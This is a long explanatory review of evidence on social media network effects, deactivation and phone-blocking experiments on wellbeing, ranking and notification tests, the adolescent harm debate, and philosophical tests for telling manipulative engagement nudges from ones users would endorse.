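*Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) reports seemingly more favourable results, but they neither confirm nor rule out a trap. In experiments with 19,923 American users of four platforms, the average value of access ranged from $78 a month for X to $101 for Facebook. Participants were asked how much money they would need to leave a platform on their own, as in the first row of the table. A high figure can mean that people enjoy the platform or that they dread being the only one off it. The same applies to the estimates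 of up to $300 billion a year that Allcott and colleagues compare with the cost of overuse.

Aral and colleagues also estimate that direct connections account for only 8 to 24 percent of a platform's value. If that is right, friends' posts are a small part of what people would miss if they left the platform. They might still feel left out when everyone at lunch is discussing a stranger's video.

The trap may also move from one app to another. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, by Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, found that people valued other social apps much more if everyone lost TikTok under the proposed American ban than if they alone left it. This is probably because their friends and favourite creators would move to those apps too.

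### Why companies may deepen the trap

A platform can grow by becoming more enjoyable or by making it more unpleasant to stay away. As examples of the second, Bursztyn and colleagues cite TikTok, which prevents people without an account from seeing the comments on videos, and X, which prevents them from reading full threads. They also suggest that companies may design notifications to highlight whatever a person would most fear missing.

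*How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes a model by the economists Akerlof, Holden and Thornton of how a harmful network can form. A few people who gain status from being visible join first. Others then lose more by staying away, and eventually even people who dislike the platform sign up. Competition for likes and followers speeds up the process, so a company can gain users by intensifying that competition, even if everyone ends up worse off.

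An ordinary A/B test would miss this kind of harm. Suppose a company tests a feature that shows people which parties their friends attended, and finds that users with the feature open the app more often than users without it. The test doesn't include a student who has no account and now hears about every party a day late. Surveying the users wouldn't reveal her experience either.

Self-control problems and social pressure can also reinforce each other. One person's overuse gives their friends more reason to be on the platform, and the friends then form their own habits. Allcott and colleagues note that their estimate leaves out this effect.

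The two-selves model can show how the combination works, if being left out lowers W, the value of time away from the app. The earlier user with v = 1.5, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 gains 1.5 from a session when W is 1. If their friends move their conversations onto the platform and W falls to 0.8, the gain rises to 2.7. The platform appears to be worth more only because the user's time away from it has become worse; the posts are no better. The company can also push harder before this user quits, because utility reaches zero when p is about 0.81 instead of 0.71.

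## What do experiments show about wellbeing?

If habit and social pressure keep people on an app longer than they would like, using it less might make them feel better. Researchers have tested this by paying people to stop using a platform and then asking about their mood. These experiments measure the effect of using a platform at all, because someone who deactivates Facebook loses alerts, like counts, family photos and neighbourhood groups as well as the ranked feed. Commentators nevertheless often cite the results as evidence about algorithms.

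To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change only the order of posts. Notifications need a separate test in which only they change, and the results can differ. If an app harms someone mainly by taking an hour of sleep, a ranking formula that makes the hour more pleasant won't help much. Another person might benefit from an app overall and still be worn down by its alerts. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on stopping or reducing social media use, but few public tests of ranking or notifications have measured wellbeing.

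### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections. Two members of the team then led a study about 20 times larger before the 2020 presidential election, as part of the partnership with Meta that also tested chronological feeds. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger study's effects on mood.

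| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the final analysis | 1,637 | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Time away | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Payment for staying away | $102 | $150 | $150 |
| Improvement, in standard deviations | 0.09 | 0.060 | 0.041 |

In 2020, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks, from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the three answers into one index.

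They also paid the control group $25 to leave for the first week. Everyone therefore knew they were in a deactivation study, so the six-week group was less likely to report feeling better just because they thought the researchers expected it. The results show the effect of five additional weeks away.

The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the Instagram result is less certain. The study had 61 main outcomes, most of them political, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. The Instagram result would pass the usual statistical test on its own, but after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, it missed the threshold they had set in advance.

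### What 0.06 standard deviations means

A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. If 1,000 people were lined up from the lowest mood to the highest, an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move the person in the middle up about 24 places. The Instagram improvement of 0.041 would move that person up about 16 places.

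Allcott and colleagues calculate that the effect, averaged over the three questions and both platforms, is as large as if 3.8 percent of people had changed their answer from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often" and nobody else had changed theirs. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Leaving Facebook therefore improved wellbeing about 22 percent as much as a typical treatment, and leaving Instagram about 15 percent as much.

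The averages may hide larger effects on some people. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice as much as any other group defined by age and sex. Among people who left Facebook, those over 35 improved more than younger ones. The researchers had not planned these comparisons for mood, so these results are tentative and need testing in another study.

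Fewer than 1 percent of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. Participants were also willing to leave for $25 a week. People who would have demanded more money may get more out of the platform, or may find it harder to stop, so the effect of leaving could be smaller or larger for them.

### Blocking the internet on a phone

*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people could not simply switch from Instagram to TikTok on their phones, because all internet access on them was blocked for two weeks. The 467 participants were iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to install an app that blocked the internet. They could still call, text and go online on a laptop. One group started at once while the other waited, and then they swapped. Americans received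 $80 in total for three surveys, whether or not they kept the block on.

In the group that started first, average screen time fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day. Their score for subjective wellbeing, which combined life satisfaction with good and bad feelings, rose from 4.65 to 5.05 on a seven-point scale. The waiting group's score rose only from 4.45 to 4.54 during the wait, then to 4.93 when its phones were blocked. Both groups also reported better mental health and did better on a computer test of sustained attention while their phones were blocked.

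Castelo and colleagues report that wellbeing improved by 0.45 standard deviations overall and mental health by 0.56. They note that the improvement in mental health is larger than the average effect of antidepressants on depression, but caution that clinical trials involve very different people.

These figures use a different scale from the deactivation results. Castelo and colleagues divided the average improvement by how much the improvements varied from person to person, while the deactivation studies divided it by how much people's mood scores differ from one another. On the deactivation studies' scale, the first group's gain over the waiting group is about 0.27 standard deviations, calculated from the published averages and standard errors. That is still more than four times the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020.

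Some of this gain may come from expectations. Participants knew that the study was about phones and wellbeing, and 83 percent had said they were motivated to use their phones less. The waiting group reported fewer lapses of attention after two weeks, before anyone in it had blocked anything, perhaps because they were already paying more attention to their habits. Expectations probably matter less for the attention test, where the improvement was about 0.23.

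Compliance was poor, which would tend to shrink the measured effect. Only 119 of the 467 participants kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days, and the main analysis includes people who never set it up. The experiment also can't show how much of the benefit came from losing social media, because the block also cut off news, games and work email.

### Small trials and pooled results

May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, combined ten randomised trials in which people cut down on social media or gave it up. After correcting for possible publication bias, they estimated that this reduced depressive symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations. If 1,000 people were lined up by the severity of their symptoms, a reduction of that size would move the person in the middle about 100 places towards the mildest.

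The ten trials had 1,491 participants in total, fewer than the 2018 Facebook experiment alone, so they cannot include the largest studies. Allcott and colleagues pooled seven earlier experiments that lasted at least a week, including the 2018 one, and gave more weight to the more precise results. The pooled effect was 0.11 standard deviations. Individual effects ranged from 0.02, in a trial with 151 people, to 0.47, in one with 140. Results this far apart are normal for small samples, which is a good reason to rely more on the larger studies.

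The studies also differ in what participants gave up, not just in size. In many small trials, people were asked to cut down on several apps at once, whereas participants in the 2020 study gave up one and kept the rest. May and colleagues found that cutting down had about twice the effect of giving up completely. The difference could be due to chance, but it would make sense if people who cut down keep the messages from friends and lose mostly idle scrolling.

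Restricting social media use does not always help. *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep*, a 2025 trial with young adults who used social media heavily, found no significant improvement in self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep or emotional wellbeing. The trial used recorded sleep data as well as questionnaires. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) also describes the findings on short breaks from social media as mixed.

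### Where the time goes

A break from an app can improve someone's mood only if what they do instead is better for them. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, tracked what people did with the time they saved. They recruited 3,500 Android users for a Facebook experiment and 2,768 for an Instagram one in 2023. For four weeks, half of each group received $4 for every hour their use fell below a personal baseline. An app on the phone recorded how long they spent on everything else.

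Compared with the control group, people spent 56 fewer minutes a day on Facebook or 35 fewer on Instagram. The saved time went to:

| | From Facebook | From Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Time off the phone | 39% | 29% |
| Snapchat and Meta's other network (Instagram or Facebook) | 6% | 16% |
| All other apps | 55% | 55% |

People spent about 14 percent of the time freed from Facebook on games, more than on any other type of app. They spent 19 percent of the time freed from Instagram on YouTube. "Off the phone" includes watching television and using a laptop, so people probably spent less time away from screens than the table suggests.

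In the 2020 election study, people moved even more of the time they saved to other apps. Allcott and colleagues found that people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the saved time on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent essentially all of it on them. The Instagram experiment therefore compared Instagram with a mixture of alternatives such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsing. If the alternatives have similar effects on mood, the measured benefit of leaving will be small even if these apps as a whole are bad for people.

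This could help explain why blocking the internet had a larger effect. During the block, people in Castelo and colleagues' trial reported spending more time with others in person, exercising and being outdoors. They also slept slightly more and felt more in control of themselves. In a statistical analysis, these changes accounted for part of the improvement in mood, but such an analysis can't prove whether they improved mood or resulted from it.

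In a study of time and money rather than mood, Goodman and colleagues estimate that access to Facebook is worth about $3.40 a day to the average user, and access to Instagram $2.10, after accounting for the annoyance of ads. People therefore have to be paid to leave, even though on average they feel slightly better afterwards. The product market trap could explain this, but people may also use Facebook for reasons other than mood. For example, someone who learns of a funeral there may be glad to know, even though the news makes them sad.

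The researchers worked for Meta on the US Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against the company. The results support Meta's argument in that case that it competes with many kinds of apps and pastimes. Meta did not fund the paper.

### Meta's own deactivation study

Meta ran its own deactivation study, called Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen in 2020. The study became public in November 2025 through a court filing by American school districts suing Meta and other platforms. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents described in *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal.

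The school districts allege that Meta then stopped the work and told staff that negative press coverage of the company had tainted the findings. They quote a staff researcher who wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that keeping quiet about the findings would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

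Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the lawsuit relies on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". According to Fast Company, he said the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects". That is, people who believe Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better without it whether or not they do.

This is a reasonable scientific objection, and it applies to nearly every trial in which people know they have given something up. It is a reason to run a better study, and Meta took part in one that same autumn. The election study gave its control group a week off Facebook, partly to reduce this problem, and also found that people felt slightly better without Facebook. The news reports don't give a sample size or effect size for Project Mercury, so we can't tell whether it found a larger effect than the other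 experiments did. It matters in court mainly as evidence of what Meta knew.

### Changing the ranking

Cunningham and colleagues report that changing only how platforms rank posts typically moves broad measures such as wellbeing, life satisfaction and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. The academic experiments behind this figure, including the one with chronological feeds, mainly measured political attitudes. The most direct evidence on wellbeing comes from Facebook.

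In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends. It then surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had the new ranking with a holdout group that kept the old one for six months. General wellbeing was the same in both groups. In another holdout test that year, 0.5 percent more people gave the highest satisfaction rating with the new ranking than without it.

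A survey this large can detect quite small differences. As a rule of thumb, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, each of two equal groups needs about

16 / d² people.

Detecting an effect of 0.05 requires 6,400 people per group. If Facebook divided its 100,000 people evenly, it could probably have detected an average effect of about 0.02. The survey is therefore good evidence that this change had at most a tiny average effect on the people surveyed over six months.

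The result is much weaker evidence that Facebook's ranking does no harm. Both groups had a ranked feed, and they differed only in the recent adjustments. If ranking by engagement makes people less happy, it could have done so equally in both groups. To test this, Facebook would need to give one group a feed ranked for a very different goal, for long enough to affect something as stable as life satisfaction.

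The two groups were also connected. Suppose a new formula rewards glamorous holiday photos, so people post more of them. Users in the holdout group will also see more, because their friends are posting for people whose feeds use the new formula. If the photos make everyone feel worse about their own summer, wellbeing will fall in both groups and comparing them won't reveal the decline.

Researchers can avoid this problem when a whole community gets a platform at once. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, and a 2022 study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students at colleges that already had it with those at colleges that did not. Allcott and colleagues report that access worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 40 percent more than the effect of Facebook in the 2020 experiment. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so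 some of the harm may come from having everybody's social life on display, regardless of how the company ranks it.

Averages can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose a ranking change lowers wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations for 5 percent of users, or 150 million people on a platform with three billion, and has no effect on anyone else. Those users' wellbeing would fall by as much as a typical psychological treatment improves it, but the average effect would be only 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 71,000 people in each group, so even Facebook's survey would probably have missed it.

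Cunningham and colleagues write that diet videos, which most people can watch without trouble, may be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Staff from several platforms told them that responses to ranking changes often differ greatly by country, age and how much people use the product. Others thought such large differences were rare. Staff at one platform advised that "a narrow scope works". They had found that they could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that general wellbeing was very hard to improve.

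### Silencing and batching notifications

The most useful trials of single features test notifications. In the laboratory, people do worse on demanding tasks when they hear their phone's alerts. Castelo and colleagues cite two field experiments in which people reported better attention when they received fewer alerts or got them in batches.

In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues used an app to control the notifications of 237 people for two weeks. Some received them as usual, some in batches, and some not at all. People who got three batches a day felt more attentive, productive and in control of their phones, and were in a better mood, than people who got notifications as usual.

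People who received no notifications had few of these benefits, and they reported more anxiety and more fear of missing out. This seems to conflict with Castelo and colleagues' results, in which the people who feared missing out the most gained the most from having the internet blocked. The difference may be that people whose phones are merely silent have to keep checking them to find out whether anything has happened, while people whose internet is blocked have nothing to check. Three batches a day also remove much of the uncertainty, because people know anything new will arrive at lunchtime or in the evening.

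If this explanation is right, a platform could make its notifications less stressful by sending the same number at times the user can predict. Systems that time alerts for engagement, such as Douyin's, send them at times the user can't predict.

However, the batching trial covered all the notifications on a phone, including family messages and calendar reminders, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from delaying alerts that a social platform had selected for engagement. A platform could test this by batching only its recommendations and asking users with and without batching about stress and attention. There is even less public evidence of this kind for features other than notifications. When Instagram hid like counts, for example, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2 percent and general wellbeing did not change.

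### The dispute about adolescents

None of the large experiments described above included anyone under 18, yet the most heated debate is about teenagers. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that the harm is substantial. They argue separately that social media is not reasonably safe for adolescents today and that its spread in the early 2010s helped cause the rise in teenage depression and anxiety that followed.

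Haidt and Rausch argue that social media harms young people, using seven lines of evidence: surveys of young people, reports from parents, teachers and clinicians, company documents, two kinds of correlational study, experiments, and natural experiments such as the spread of Facebook through colleges. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 25 percent of American teenage girls said social media harmed their mental health and 50 percent said it harmed their sleep. Haidt and Rausch also asked Americans aged 18 to 27 which products they wished nobody had invented. Nearly half named TikTok, 34 percent Instagram and 15 percent YouTube.

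Many teenagers report benefits too. In the Pew survey, 74 percent said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52 percent said it helped them feel accepted or supported. Haidt and Rausch argue that such reports don't show the platforms are safe, because teenagers would also report benefits from alcohol, and a product is unsafe if it harms a substantial share of its users.

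Haidt and Rausch also argue for a modest standard of proof, the "preponderance of the evidence" that American civil courts use. They reason that if society wrongly decides social media is unsafe, children will wait until 16 to open accounts and find other ways to talk to their friends, whereas millions of children will suffer if it wrongly decides social media is safe. They admit that they are arguing for one side and urge people to read their critics.

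The psychologist Candice Odgers is one of the best-known critics. In *The great rewiring* (2024), her *Nature* review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, she writes that hundreds of researchers have looked for the large effects he describes and have mostly found none, or small and mixed ones. Most of the data are correlational. She argues that studies following young people over time tend to show that those with existing mental health problems use social media more or differently, not that the platforms made them ill. She worries that blaming social media will distract from other causes of distress and from the help young people need.

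The two sides can make the same correlation between time on social media and depression sound negligible or large. Reviews cited by May and colleagues put it between 0.11 and 0.17, which means that time on social media accounts for only about 1 to 3 percent of the variation in depression. One of these reviews also found that adolescents' risk of depressive symptoms rises by 13 percent with each additional hour a day. If the increases compound, a teenager who spends five hours a day, which Haidt and Rausch say is close to the American average, has a risk about 84 percent higher than one who spends none.

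Neither figure shows what causes what. A depressed teenager may spend more time online to look for company or a distraction. Allcott and colleagues checked how well such correlations predict experimental results by applying the usual methods, including following the same people over time, to participants in the 2020 election study. The resulting estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some suggested that leaving a platform would make people feel worse when it made them feel better. This undermines confident claims based on correlations on either side of the debate.

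The experiments are also consistent with both positions. The effect of 0.041 for Instagram supports the view that the harm is small. People who think it is large can cite the effect of 0.111 for young women, who are closest in age to the girls Haidt and Rausch worry about, and can add that one person leaving one app for five extra weeks is weak evidence about the effects of a childhood spent on several.

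Allcott and colleagues make a rough comparison between the effect of leaving Instagram and the long-term decline in young Americans' mental health. Psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, and leaving Instagram improved the mood of people that age by about 17 percent of that amount. They warn that this does not mean Instagram caused 17 percent of the decline. The effect of a whole generation adopting an app over 15 years could be much larger than the effect of leaving it for a few weeks, or smaller if other things were responsible.

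Much of the harm that Haidt and Rausch document also comes from content and contact, such as bullying, violent videos and sexual approaches by strangers. In an internal Instagram survey, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. A feed that ended after 50 posts would not stop those advances. The complaints about sleep relate more closely to how platforms prolong use. Haidt and Rausch quote a court filing about TikTok's own research, in which every participant said it was especially hard to manage their time on TikTok compared with other platforms.

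## How can a manipulative nudge be told from one the user would endorse?

Identifying manipulative nudges requires a standard for judging how a nudge influences a person, and economists, legal scholars and philosophers have proposed several. Records of screen time can't show which nudges are manipulative, because people can find an app hard to put down without being manipulated, just as they can stay up too late with a good novel. Surveys of mood can't either, because people can be manipulated without becoming unhappy.

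### Better off, as judged by themselves

By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, a good nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves", so the user decides whether a platform's nudge is good, not the platform. Under this standard, even a company's sincere belief that its users need more social contact can't justify an extra alert.

Whether a user would endorse a nudge can depend on when they judge it. They might enjoy a stranger's video at half past ten, regret watching it at midnight and have forgotten it by breakfast. A company that relies on revealed preference counts only the tap on the alert. Reflective endorsement is the approval a person would give after understanding an influence and thinking it over, so it gives more weight to calmer moments. It covers the method as well as the result. The user may like the video and still object to an alert that implied a friend had posted it.

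Thaler and Sunstein add a publicity principle, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, that bars a government from choosing a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. They recommend it to companies too. Some engagement-optimised nudges would fail this test. For example, the states suing Meta say it considered sending teenagers more alerts because they tolerate more, a plan a company would struggle to defend in public.

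But many dubious designs have a respectable public defence. Netflix can truthfully call autoplay a convenience, because many viewers find it convenient. Sunstein (2015) later went further in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, concluding that a person's consent can justify manipulating them, but that being open about it cannot.

### Three accounts of manipulation

A person can benefit from a nudge that manipulates them. In Sunstein's example, a seller manipulates a buyer into choosing a car, and the buyer ends up enjoying it. To explain what was wrong in such a case, we need an account of manipulation that doesn't depend on the outcome.

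In 2015, Sunstein called an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. The word "sufficiently" matters because a friend's cheerful tone doesn't appeal to reflection either, and few people would call it manipulative. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein prefers the wording "does not respect" this capacity. He admits that neither version covers every case.

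He accepts most defaults if the people who set them hide nothing and make it easy to opt out. One exception is a social platform's default of showing each user whatever will keep them online, such as conspiracy theories for one person and make-up videos for another. Many of these users would choose something else on reflection, and changing the settings takes effort. He also thinks it fair to call a supermarket manipulative if it puts sweets at the checkout to catch impulse buyers.

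*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. In this account, a manipulator intentionally steers a person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide, and the person isn't aware of this and couldn't easily discover it. A manipulator can lie, but can also use true statements. For example, a psychiatrist's ads could be entirely accurate but target people who seem to be depressed, at the times of day when they feel worst.

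In their view, a nutrition label is not manipulative, because its purpose is plain and it helps people think. They call the healthy cafeteria "plausibly manipulative", since it works through a bias that diners don't notice, but say the benefit might justify it.

The philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at the state of mind that the influence produces. His *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Good advice can do this too, so he needs a further condition. He gives one in his 1996 account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), where he holds that there are ideals for beliefs, attention and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them.

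Platforms could manipulate users in several ways. An alert that implies a friend posted a video when they didn't creates a false belief. A red badge can draw as much attention to a trivial update as to a message from a child's school. A notice that a friend will be "so disappointed" by a broken streak may make the user feel guiltier than the situation deserves.

In a 2020 article, Noggle extended the account to pressure. People who give in to nagging may have no false beliefs, but they act against their better judgement, which Noggle also counts as a mistake. On this view, manipulating people means influencing them by getting them to make a mistake. Someone who keeps scrolling after their reflective self wants to stop, as in the two-selves model, could be making this kind of mistake.

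### Hidden, harmful or intended?

The sharpest disagreement is over whether manipulation must be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative, though all three are hard to miss. Sunstein agrees that manipulation can be open, and gives the example of someone who says they will be devastated if a friend misses their birthday party.

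Susser and colleagues reply that such people are usually trying to manipulate and failing to conceal it. Once the friend sees what is going on, they can consider the pressure when deciding whether to give in. This fits some cases but seems too optimistic about others. A person can understand how a streak counter works and still send a blank photo just before midnight to keep the streak going.

The dispute matters for platforms because many of their nudges, such as streak counters and autoplay timers, are visible. If manipulation must be hidden, these nudges are not manipulative, however strongly they affect people. But the user may see a nudge without knowing why it arrived. The phone's owner can read the alert about the stranger's video, but can't see the prediction that led the platform to send it at half past ten. Susser and colleagues suggest that manipulation may come in degrees, depending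 on how well people understand the attempts to influence them.

On all of these accounts, a person can be manipulated without ending up worse off. Anne Barnhill, another philosopher, follows Noggle but adds that the effect is typically not in the person's interest. Sunstein rejects this addition because of cases like the enjoyable car. He is also wary of tying manipulation to mistakes, since manipulating a smoker into not smoking might prevent a mistake. Noggle's supporters could answer that the smoker made the right choice for a bad reason, such as an invented statistic.

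Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation always does some harm, even when it improves a person's life, because it interferes with how they make decisions. They compare it to waking up to find a lifelong bad habit gone, which would leave a person glad but also confused and suspicious. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, objects that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. If that is right, researchers need to test whether online manipulation makes people less able to run their own lives, rather than assume it does.

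All three accounts involve intention. Sunstein says manipulation requires an intentional manipulator, Susser and colleagues include intention in their definition, and Noggle wrote in 1996 of an "attempt" to influence. The accounts are therefore hard to apply to a nudge that software selected from thousands of variants, which is one reason to judge nudges by several tests at once.

### Five tests and their counterexamples

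Some philosophers doubt that any definition can cover every case. The encyclopedia describes a 2025 book in which Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has several typical features, none of which is always present. Barnhill suggests asking whether an influence has particular features, such as being hidden or playing on a weakness, even if people can't agree on a definition.

The accounts above suggest five tests for engagement-optimised nudges. Each is useful but gives the wrong answer in some cases. The examples in the table are invented.

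| Test | Manipulative, but passes | Acceptable, but fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval: would an informed user approve? | An app announces fake maintenance at 11 p.m. to get a user to bed, and the user is later grateful | An honest request to buy the paid version, which the user would rather not see |
| Disclosure: does it still work once the user knows how and why it is there? | A guilt-inducing message on the page for deleting an account | A practice scam email that staff have agreed to receive from their employer |
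| Refusal: is it as easy to refuse as to accept? | Equal "yes" and "no" buttons under a false claim that a friend is waiting | A time limit that the user chose because it is hard to override |
| Weakness: does it avoid exploiting moments when people are tired, lonely or rushed? | A false low-stock notice that every shopper sees at noon | A reminder the user scheduled for the hour when they usually give in |
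| Lost use: would the platform keep it if it helped users but lowered use? | A well-meaning company invents a health scare to get people off their phones | Alerts about messages from close family, which the company would drop if they stopped raising visits |

The approval test comes closest to what reflective endorsement means, but platforms rarely explain a nudge to users and ask what they think. When they don't, the tests of disclosure, refusal and weakness can still provide evidence. If an alert stops working when people learn why they received it, they were probably responding to something they would have rejected. If a company puts "yes" on a large button and "no" three screens away, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that users approve.

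A platform could run the disclosure test as an experiment with three randomly assigned groups. The first would get the usual alert. The second would get the same alert with the line "We sent this now because you often open the app when you are bored." The third would get the alert with an equally long but uninformative line, since extra text alone might put people off. If 8 percent of the first and third groups opened the alert but only 3 percent of the second did, most of the alert's effect would have depended on people not knowing why they received it.

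The lost-use test is about the company's incentives. A nudge can serve users well for years because their interests match the company's, then change when those interests diverge. Sunstein argues that the ethical objection to manipulation is stronger when the manipulator is self-interested and succeeds in bypassing people's deliberation. Only the company can say directly whether a nudge passes this test, but its launch records could show what it did when an earlier change improved users' experience and reduced their time in the app.

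### Five features put to the tests

The next table applies the tests to typical versions of five features. The countdown has two rows because the answers depend on whether the deadline is real.

| Feature | Would informed users approve? | Works once disclosed? | As easy to refuse? | Avoids exploiting weakness? | Kept if use fell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | Some would | Yes | No, if the switch is hard to find | Often not | Doubtful |
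| Streak reminder | Some would | Usually | Easy to swipe away, but the record is lost | Often not | Doubtful |
| Self-set bedtime alert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, it helps with one | Yes, if the user controls it |
| Private-by-default teenage account | Most probably would | Yes | Depends on the user's age | Yes | More likely, as privacy already limits reach |
| Countdown to a real deadline | Some would | Yes | Yes | Depends on timing | Doubtful |
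| Countdown to a false deadline | No | Mostly not | Yes | No, it creates false urgency | Doubtful |

Accounts of manipulation disagree about autoplay, and so do users. Autoplay announces the next episode on the screen, so it hardly fits accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence. Noggle's later account would count it as manipulative only when it works by getting viewers to keep watching against their own judgement. A parent holding a sleeping baby may be grateful not to have to reach for the remote, while a student who meant to stop after one episode may watch three and resent it. The same person can approve of autoplay on a Saturday and object to it on a Tuesday before an early shift.

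Switching the default to "off" would not solve this. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 viewers, 600 would choose autoplay on reflection, 400 would not, and only one in ten ever finds the switch. Starting with autoplay on would leave 360 people with a setting they would reject, while starting with it off would leave 540 without one they would like. Asking everyone once, with equally prominent answers, could suit nearly all of them, and Netflix could still offer a quick way to change the answer for one evening.

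A streak reminder works through people's dislike of losses. Sunstein thinks appeals to that dislike may or may not be manipulative. He sees a good argument for allowing a public campaign that tells people how much they will lose by wasting energy, because they can still work out whether saving it is worth the trouble. He is much more critical of banks that urged customers to "STAY PROTECTED" by signing up for costly overdraft programmes. The banks used alarm to sell something that often wasn't in the customer's interest.

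For someone learning Spanish, a streak can be like the energy campaign. It counts practice they want to do, and the reminder helps them do it. Another person may have stopped learning months ago and now taps through the easiest exercise each night to protect a 400-day record. The app sends both people the same reminder. The difference is whether, on reflection, they still care about what they're afraid of losing, which the streak counter can't measure.

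The self-set bedtime alert passes most clearly, because the user chose both the goal and the time. It arrives at a weak moment, but it helps the user resist and doesn't exploit the weakness. Susser and colleagues similarly ask whether a nudge exploits a vulnerability or tries to correct it. The alert can still stop deserving approval, since the user may start working nights or the company may add a line about three new videos to watch before bed. An app could deal with the first problem by asking every few months whether the user still wants the alert.

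A private-by-default account raises the question of who should judge what serves a teenager. Most 14-year-olds would probably be glad that strangers can't see their posts if they understood the risks, but a 17-year-old musician looking for an audience might not be. If both can switch to a public account in a few taps, the default is an ordinary nudge. If the 14-year-old needs a parent's permission, the platform has added a restriction, which needs a different justification, such as the user's age and the danger of unwanted contact.

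Countdowns show most clearly why the facts behind a prompt matter. A timer that restarts whenever the page reloads misleads shoppers, and it loses much of its force once they know. A real deadline is useful to someone who has compared jackets for a week and is waiting for a sale. But Susser and colleagues list countdown clocks among the things that can hurry or undermine deliberation, and a shop can set a real deadline purely to do that. Someone who first sees the jacket at one in the morning, with nine minutes left, has little chance to think even though the deadline is real.

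### Is there a true preference to consult?

The approval test assumes there is a fact about what a person would want on reflection. The economist Robert Sugden thinks there often isn't. In his reply to Sunstein, Sugden (2017) argues that *Nudge* switches between two readings of "as judged by themselves". On the first reading, people admit to a self-control problem and want help with it. On the second, the choice architect works out what they would choose if they made no errors.

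He objects to the second reading because nobody has an independent way to identify the errors. Suppose a diner takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. We could say the diner really prefers fruit and the cake's position caused a mistake. We could equally say the opposite. If the choice depends on the arrangement, we can't use it to decide on an arrangement.

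Sunstein grants that in some cases people prefer whichever option they were given first. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context-dependent preferences*, quotes his example of Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch, but if she had started with an expensive plan, she would have preferred that one. In *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) separates cases like Mary's from those in which people have a clear prior goal and those in which they want help with self-control. For Mary, he proposes looking directly at her welfare, or at what informed people select when they have to choose actively.

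Neither proposal satisfies Sugden. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), an outline of his rejoinder, he objects that once welfare can override a person's own preferences, nudgers can pursue their own interests. Active choice is less open to this objection but doesn't escape it, because someone still words the question and decides when to ask it.

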